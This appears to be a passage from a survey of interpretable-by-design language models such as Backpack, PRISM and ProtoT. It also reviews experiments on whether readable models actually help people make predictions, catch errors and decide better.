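Another line of work leaves most of the transformer alone and changes how it builds its predictions. An early version appeared in *Backpack Language Models* (2023). The model learns several lists of numbers, called sense vectors, for every word. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023), which adapts the design to Chinese, gives the formula for the final hidden state as

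o = Σ_j Σ_ℓ α_ℓj C(x_j)_ℓ

Here C(x_j)_ℓ is sense ℓ of the word at position j, and α_ℓj is a non-negative weight that depends on the context. Suppose that one sense of "bank" adds 4 to the logit of "loan" and another adds 4 to the logit of "shore". If the context gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.1, "loan" gets 2.8 and "shore" gets 0.4. The context changes only the weights, so someone who has seen which words a sense promotes knows its effect in every sentence.

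Nobody labelled the senses, and some are useful but unlike dictionary senses. Sense 14, for instance, links verbs to their typical objects. The weights are harder to understand because another neural network computes them, and the formula doesn't show why the money sense got 0.7.

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, replace word senses with prototypes, which stand for groups of similar contexts in the training text. Their model, PRISM, works like this:

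1. An ordinary transformer computes the final hidden state z.
2. The software measures the cosine similarity between z and every prototype p_i. This is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. It sets negative similarities to zero and keeps only the highest, for example 32 out of 16,384. The similarities it keeps are the activations a_i.
4. It adds up the active prototypes, each multiplied by its activation. The residual r is whatever part of z this sum misses.

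The logits are then

ℓ = Wr + Σ a_i W p_i

where W holds the output parameters of every token. With invented numbers, let z be (3, 4) and let two prototypes be (5, 0) and (0, 4). The similarities are 0.6 and 0.8, so the prototypes add up to (3, 3.2), and the residual is (0, 0.8). If the parameters for "glue" are (1, 0.5), its logit is 3.0 from the first prototype, 1.6 from the second and 0.4 from the residual, or 5.0 in total.

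This is nearly the same algebra as Steerling-8B's, and the split is again exact for any prototypes. Two extra losses make the prototypes meaningful. One pulls each prototype towards the most similar hidden state in the current batch of text, and the other pulls each hidden state towards its nearest prototype. Afterwards, the software finds training passages where a prototype is highly active, and another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, writes a short name for the prototype.

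In one example, a small model continues the sentence "Timmy learned that even if something breaks, it can be fixed with a little". One prototype, for common phrases, mostly supports "bit". Another supports "help" and "work", and a third supports "love", "care" and words similar to "patience", such as "effort". A reader can look up passages behind each prototype.

The extra losses changed the prototypes much more than they changed performance. In models trained on children's stories, the average similarity between a prototype and its closest hidden state rose from 0.18 to 0.99, while the prediction loss rose only from 1.244 to 1.251. For a sentence about a birthday cake, the leading prototype promoted "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" without the extra losses, and "cake", "pastry" and "batter" with them. Adding prototypes to a finished model worked less well, reaching a similarity of 0.47 at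 best, which supports the argument for building interpretability into training from the start.

### What prototypes cost

For comparison, Ley and colleagues trained ordinary models with the same transformer, data and training settings. Guide Labs did not report such a comparison for the full-size Steerling-8B. The table gives average accuracy on seven standard tests after 10 billion training tokens.

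| Parameters and training text | Ordinary model | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million, FineWeb-Edu | 44.23 | 42.91 |
| 350 million, FineWeb-Edu | 46.20 | 44.88 |
| 760 million, FineWeb-Edu | 47.35 | 45.22 |
| 1.6 billion, FineWeb-Edu | 48.89 | 48.95 |
| 1.6 billion, Nemotron | 49.67 | 47.32 |

The tie at 1.6 billion parameters may be due to the settings rather than scale, because that run also used twice as many prototypes and kept far fewer active (32 instead of 256). On the Nemotron text, PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to reach the accuracy that the ordinary model had after 10 billion. PRISM's extra components add only 1.7 per cent to the parameters of the largest model and slow training by about 3 per cent.

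The residual also matters in the small story models, where removing it raised the loss by 0.64, nearly doubling perplexity. Removing the prototypes raised the loss by about 8, so they account for most of the prediction, but an explanation that ignored the residual would leave out something important.

Prototypes also make it faster to search for influential training text. For each training token, the software stores only the few prototypes that were active and some related numbers. Scoring a query was 470 times faster than with EK-FAC, a standard method that estimates how training examples affect a model's output. The two methods' rankings overlapped substantially, but Ley and colleagues do not treat EK-FAC as ground truth. They leave the direct test, removing the passages and retraining the model, for later work.

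To test whether the model could be controlled, they used keywords to pick out 86 prototypes linked to sexual content and subtracted their contributions while the model generated text. Across 50,000 pairs of texts, a language model's rating of sexual content fell from 0.668 to 0.154 on a scale from 0 to 2, and its quality rating barely changed. But the base model scored only about 1 out of 2 for quality, so it is unclear how well this would work in a model that people would want to use.

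### Prototypes in place of attention

PRISM's prototypes are at the output, and the transformer below them is as opaque as Steerling-8B's. In *Prototype Transformer*, Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) put prototypes in every layer. Their model, ProtoT, replaces attention with 32 channels per layer, which carry all communication between positions and each have their own prototype.

A "write gate" compares each earlier token with the prototypes and divides the token's information among the channels. Each channel keeps a running average of the information it receives, in which older tokens count for less. A "read gate" sets how much the current position takes from each channel.

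Suppose a channel received 80 per cent of the token "nurse" two positions ago and 10 per cent of "table" one position ago, and its memory fades by a factor of 0.9 per step. The weights are 0.9² × 0.8 = 0.648 for "nurse" and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for "table". Dividing each weight by their sum shows that 88 per cent of the channel's content is "nurse". The model learns a separate fading factor for each channel, so a reader can see how long each channel retains information. A factor of 0.5 halves a token's influence after one step, and a factor of 0.99 halves it after about 69.

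Mixing unrelated topics in one channel blurs them, so training favours specialised channels. Yordanov and colleagues found channels for dates, illnesses and school stories, among others. Disrupting a channel associated with women lowered the probability of the word "women" by up to 16.6 per cent, while disrupting one associated with men raised it by up to 17 per cent. The average drop across the test sentences was about 3 per cent.

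Yordanov and colleagues had GPT-5.1 read the text that most activated each channel and rate from 1 to 10 how clearly its main theme stood apart from others. ProtoT averaged 6.5, the best sparse autoencoder on a comparable transformer 5.9, and that transformer's attention heads 5.0. GPT-5.1 also found almost four unrelated themes in the average ProtoT channel, so a single name for a channel often leaves out a lot. The researchers advise treating the names as approximations.

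ProtoT predicts text less well than a standard transformer of the same size, with a perplexity of 29.5 against 25.8. It also handles long texts poorly. Doubling the context of small models from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens improved the standard transformer's perplexity from 62.7 to 61.9 but worsened ProtoT's from 80.7 to 83.0. The likely cause is the limited capacity of the channels, which also encourages them to specialise. However, a language-model judge rated ProtoT's writing above the standard transformer's, which shows that perplexity does not measure every aspect of quality, although both models were very small.

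### The designs side by side

| | Steerling-8B | Weight-sparse transformers | PRISM | ProtoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable part | Last step, from concepts to logits | Full path from input to answer, for one narrow task | Last step, from prototypes to logits | Flow of information between positions, in every layer |
| Source of meanings | Set in advance for known concepts, discovered for the rest | Discovered | Discovered, then matched to training passages | Discovered |
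| Largest scale | 8 billion parameters | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 1.6 billion parameters | About 40 million parameters, judging by its dimensions |
| Capability cost | Unknown at full size | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Up to 2.35 points of average accuracy | 14% higher perplexity |
| Main measures of success | Label prediction, independence, concepts' share of logits, match between labels and tokens | Number of connections in a circuit | Similarity of prototypes to real hidden states, size of the residual | Language model's ratings of themes, effect of disrupting a channel |

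The two designs that scaled furthest change only the last step. Those that make the network's internals readable are much smaller and incur a larger penalty. Four designs from three teams are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern makes sense. A residual at the output can restore whatever the readable part missed, while a constraint inside every layer affects all the calculations that follow.

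Interpretable designs show signs of converging at the output. Backpack models, PRISM and Steerling-8B all turn the logits into a sum of terms that people can inspect, and the last two add a residual to protect performance. In Vincenti's terms, these designs share an operational principle but not a normal configuration. Researchers disagree about where meanings should come from, even within Guide Labs. Steerling-8B begins with more than 33,000 labels, while PRISM begins with none. Adebayo, of Guide Labs, co-authored the PRISM paper, which appeared in July 2026, a month before the company published its full report on Steerling-8B.

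### Different tools or an immature field?

The designs arguably serve different needs. Prototypes suit someone worried about copyright, who wants to know which training passages a sentence resembles. A company that wants to keep a chatbot off certain subjects needs named topics. A scientist who wants to know how a model counts brackets needs a circuit, and may not mind if the model is tiny and expensive.

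Mature engineering can also have more than one layout, but designers of piston engines knew which cylinder arrangement suited which kind of cooling. Nobody has comparable rules for choosing between a concept library and a set of prototypes. The teams also don't confine themselves to separate problems. Ley and colleagues want to put prototypes inside the transformer's layers to trace how one prototype leads to another, which would compete directly with sparse circuits.

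The details of each design are also still changing. Yordanov and colleagues call ProtoT the first iteration of the model. The OpenAI team found a bug in the schedule for making some of its models' parameters sparse, but kept the bug after noticing that fixing it seemed to make the models slightly worse. That was sensible for research, but it shows how little theory guided the choice. Designers cannot yet say which design to use. Immaturity seems the better explanation for this, since different needs explain at most why several designs will survive.

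### Could one benchmark rank them?

Ranking the designs by capability would be straightforward but expensive. It would require training each design, and an ordinary model for comparison, at the same size, on the same text and with the same compute.

Interpretability is harder to compare because each team's measures depend on the parts its own design has. A weight-sparse transformer, for example, has no concept library to check labels against. Counting the connections in one of PRISM's circuits would mostly measure the ordinary transformer underneath and would miss what the prototypes contribute. Barez and colleagues argue for standardised evaluation and propose a five-dimension framework for claims about a model's internals, but a shared framework does not by itself produce a single ranking.

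A common test would have to measure something outside the model. For instance, each team could try to remove the same behaviour, and judges would record how far it fell, how much other performance suffered and whether the team had predicted both. The studies of PRISM and Steerling-8B already use language-model ratings from 0 to 2 for this kind of experiment, but on different behaviours, so the published scores are not comparable. Even a shared test would mainly reward control, so ordinary fine-tuning might win without making the model easier to understand.

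Asking people to predict a model's mistakes would come closer to testing understanding. The OpenAI team predicted from a circuit that its model would make mistakes on long lists, and a benchmark could ask people to make similar predictions using concepts, prototypes or channels. The tasks would need to be easy enough for a model with 40 million parameters but still reveal something about one with 8 billion, so a single test may not work for all four designs at their present sizes.

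## Do interpretable models help the people who use them?

A birdwatcher can correct a false "black cap" in a concept bottleneck only by looking at the concept, noticing that it is wrong and knowing enough about birds to fix it. Real users may ignore the explanation, believe it when it is wrong, or already know everything in it. A model can therefore be easy to read and still help nobody. Experiments with people can test four things:

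- Prediction: can people tell what the model will output? Researchers often call this simulation.
- Error detection: do people notice when the output is wrong?
- Correction: can people change the model or its concepts so that the output improves?
- Decisions: do people choose better with the model than they would alone, or with the same model and no explanation?

Someone can succeed at one of these and fail at another. For example, a person who could reproduce a model's arithmetic perfectly would predict every output but might still accept the wrong ones.

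### The apartment with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, with one exception, the same predicted price. The researchers varied only whether the model used two of those facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and whether people could see its coefficients.

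In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more. Before seeing each of the model's predictions, they guessed what it would be. People who could see the two-feature model guessed most accurately, while those who could see all eight coefficients guessed least accurately, worse even than people who saw no coefficients.

Being able to predict the model did not change how people used it. People who saw the simple model said they were more confident in it, but they followed it no more closely than others followed the hidden eight-feature model. On ordinary apartments, people would have done better on average by copying the model.

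The last apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, was chosen so that the model would overprice it. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its estimate by $700,000. People with no model gave lower estimates than people with one. Among people with a model, those who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price than those who couldn't.

A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave the same results. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they learned about the model, and visible coefficients no longer made them worse at correcting it. This experiment also measured "weight of advice", the fraction of the distance people moved from their first estimate towards the model's prediction. Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1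 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the simple visible model and the complex hidden one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a red warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Visible coefficients again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no warning, but the difference was no longer significant among those who saw one.

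The researchers had designed the trap by reading the model's coefficients and seeing that it overvalued bathrooms. Readability helped specialists looking for a flaw, as it had helped the team that found the asthma error, but it did not help people pricing one apartment after another.

### Emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of concept bottlenecks with real users, reported in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Emails were familiar to participants and the sparrows were not. However, the sparrow concepts, such as "striped chest", were easy to check, while the email concepts, such as "time pressure", were partly a matter of opinion.

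Each person classified ten items with one of four kinds of help, assigned at random. The model had six concepts for each task and, on its own, classified eight of the ten items correctly.

| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

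In both studies, people who saw concepts did significantly better than people with no help. But the effect of interpretability itself, which is the difference between seeing a label and seeing a label with concepts, was only two to four points and was not statistically significant in either study.

Fixed concepts had a larger effect on the emails that the model misclassified than on the overall scores. People who saw only the model's label were right on 55 per cent of these emails, and people who also saw fixed concepts were right on 68 per cent. The model was wrong on only a fifth of the emails, so this 13-point gain adds less than three points to the overall score. The sparrow study found no significant effect of this kind. People who could change the concepts were right on 60 per cent of the sparrows that the model got wrong. The published averages imply that unaided people scored roughly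 70 per cent on the same sparrows, so the model may still have misled some users.

People changed wrongly detected concepts more often than correct ones. In the sparrow study, they changed 33 per cent of the wrong concepts and 5 per cent of the correct ones. They were right on 88 per cent of the items where they changed something and 79 per cent of the others. With emails, they changed 22 per cent of the wrong concepts and 9 per cent of the correct ones, but their answers were no more accurate on the emails where they made changes.

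Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottlenecks, especially interactive ones, can do better than an unexplained label. For interactive concepts, this conclusion depends on excluding the 30 of 86 people in the sparrow study who never changed a concept. The rest scored 86 per cent, against 79 per cent with labels alone (p = 0.049). But the exclusion means the comparison is no longer random. The people who used the feature may have tried harder, and nobody removed the less diligent people from the labels-only group. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference with emails, which is some evidence against the objection, although effort might matter more when the task is unfamiliar.

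They advise using these models when a task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to recognise and users are willing to interact. The advice is sensible, but task familiarity and concept clarity both changed between the two studies, so the results cannot show which mattered. The conditions were also favourable, because the team chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the concept labels by hand.

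An earlier pair of studies had mixed results. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had 104 people play Blackjack with a model that suggested moves. With an accurate model, players who saw its concepts, such as the total of their cards, chose the best move 91.0 per cent of the time, compared with 84.6 per cent for those who saw only its suggestion. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81.4 and 78.1 per cent. Letting players change the concepts brought no significant further gain.

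In the other study, 12 dermatology specialists and trainees diagnosed skin conditions. They changed concepts 93 times, but the model's diagnosis changed only 14 times.

### Additive models, prototypes and clinics

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), seeing how a good model worked did not make people significantly more willing to use it. The study asked 280 people to predict bicycle rentals, showing some of them the curves of an additive model and others nothing of how it worked. Of those who saw the curves, 63.9 per cent chose to use the model, compared with 60.2 per cent of those who did not. Letting people adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles had a much larger effect, raising use from 51.1 to 73.9 per cent.

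People who saw the curves had an average error of 108.8 bicycles, compared with 115.9 for the others. The model's error was about 80. The difference between the groups was again not significant, but Bohlen and colleagues calculated that reliably detecting such a small effect would take 1,289 participants. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

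Prototype designs have had some success. *DisParQ* (2026) showed 120 people a visual concept that a model had learned and asked them to find the matching region in a new picture. They were right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 60 and 52 per cent for two rival designs. This tests whether people can recognise a concept, but not whether they can use it. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to testing practical use. It compared two groups of 25 people watching a simulated driving system and found that examples of typical situations helped people anticipate the system's failures.

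*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a small pilot with 33 people, suggests that predicting a model's answer and judging whether it is correct may require different explanations. It compared a bird classifier that analyses each part of the bird separately with Grad-CAM, a post-hoc heat map. When people chose among explanations for four possible species, their choice matched the model's answer 51.5 per cent of the time with the part-based design and 38.4 per cent with Grad-CAM. When they judged whether a hidden prediction was correct, they were right 53.4 per cent of the time with the part-based design and 64.6 per cent with Grad-CAM, while guessing would give 50 per cent. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so a larger study could reverse either result.

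Some evidence from medicine also favours concept-based explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes promising results in six studies of them. In the largest, with 46 participants, clinicians found explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality useful in 75 per cent of cases. For prostate scans, two studies with ten radiologists each found little benefit from methods that highlight parts of the image. A study of seven radiologists reported that interactive concepts helped with understanding, trust and the accuracy of scoring. These samples are small, and clinicians who find an explanation useful may not make better diagnoses. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, a model's predictions made clinicians' estimates more accurate, but adding explanations did not significantly change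 their trust in the model or their reliance on it.

There appear to be no comparable studies of the decisions people make with concept-based language models. Madsen and colleagues used another language model to judge Steerling-8B's steered text, and their human study of the Atlas labels tested the names rather than people's decisions. Basu and colleagues tested corrections on medical cases, but software chose and changed the concepts, so the experiment does not show what a doctor would have done with those concepts.

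### Bad interfaces or untrained users?

A defender of interpretable models could argue, with good evidence, that these modest results come from the way researchers presented the models. In the apartment study, one sentence in red largely removed the harm caused by showing the coefficients. Bohlen and colleagues showed their curves only once, before the task began, and did not measure whether anyone studied them. Furby and colleagues gave people continuous sliders for concepts that were simply true or false.

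Lack of training is harder to assess. In the experiment in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025), everyone first completed an interactive tutorial on reading an additive model's curves, so the results can't show how much the tutorial helped. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested 25 people on two kinds of additive model in the same order, so practice could have affected the comparison.

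In Bogani's sparrow study, a third of the people who could change concepts never did. This result is harder to explain away, because the display had only six coloured boxes and people completed two practice trials.

An experiment could separate the causes by independently varying whether people see concepts or only a label, whether they receive thorough training, and whether the interface makes them check each concept before answering. The resulting eight groups would all use the same model on the same items. The groups that see only labels need training too, because anyone who studies sparrows for an hour will get better at identifying them.

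Suppose training raises accuracy from 79 to 81 per cent with labels alone, and from 80 to 87 per cent with concepts. Of the seven-point gain with concepts, two points probably come from knowing more about sparrows and five from learning to use the concepts. Subtracting the gain with labels alone would measure the effect of the interface in the same way. Requiring everyone to check the concepts would also avoid comparing diligent people who chose to check them with everyone else.

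If neither training nor a better interface helped, the explanation might add nothing. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, show how to check this. They prove that an explanation computed from a model's input and prediction cannot improve the decisions of an ideal user who already has both. It can only help real people use information they would otherwise miss, so researchers should first calculate how much information people miss without it.

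In one of their examples, a doctor scores 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for one that finds none and 0.5 for doing no biopsy. If 40 per cent of patients have the disease and the doctor knows nothing else about them, the best policy is never to do a biopsy, which scores 0.5. A scan then divides the patients into two equal groups, in which 70 and 10 per cent have the disease. Doing biopsies only in the first group scores (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6. If doctors already score 0.59 without an explanation of the scan, no explanation can help much. If they score 0.52 both with and without one, they have failed to use available information.

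### Is there a test to run before release?

Research on interpretable models has no standard user test. One candidate is HIVE, a 2022 protocol for visual explanations, which *Keeping Parts Honest* adapted for its pilot. But *Tell me why* (2025), which presents another prototype design, says such protocols don't apply to its own model. Bogani and colleagues offer their experiment as a method others can reuse with different datasets. None of these tests has an agreed passing score.

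Testing with users is also rare. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers and found 128 with a human study, or 0.7 per cent. Their keyword search could have missed some studies, and not every paper on explanation needs a human study, but 0.7 per cent is still very low for a field whose purpose is to help people understand models.

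A designer could still build a reasonable test from existing methods:

1. Name the users and the decision, and calculate how much room they have to improve.
2. Assign people at random to no help, a label alone, the real explanation or a fake one that looks similar.
3. Include model errors about as often as they will occur in practice, and report the results on them separately.
4. Set the pass mark in advance, and count everyone, including people who ignore the explanation.

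A fake explanation is a useful control because people may respond to the presence of an explanation, whatever it contains. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that influenced a model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Without the random highlighting for comparison, most of the 10-point gain would have been wrongly credited to the explanation.

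If a test showed that an interpretable model helped people, the result would apply only to the users and the decision tested. Testing each use is manageable for a skin-cancer classifier but much harder for a language model that people use for everything from tenancy advice to code. Auditors would also need a different test from ordinary users, such as finding a flaw that researchers had planted in a model.

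Guo and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which an auditor had to decide whether a model's training text had included toxic comments. Three features from a sparse autoencoder contained nearly all the useful information, but showing the auditor five features raised its accuracy by only 4 percentage points. The auditor was a language model, Qwen3-14B, so human auditors might have done better or worse.
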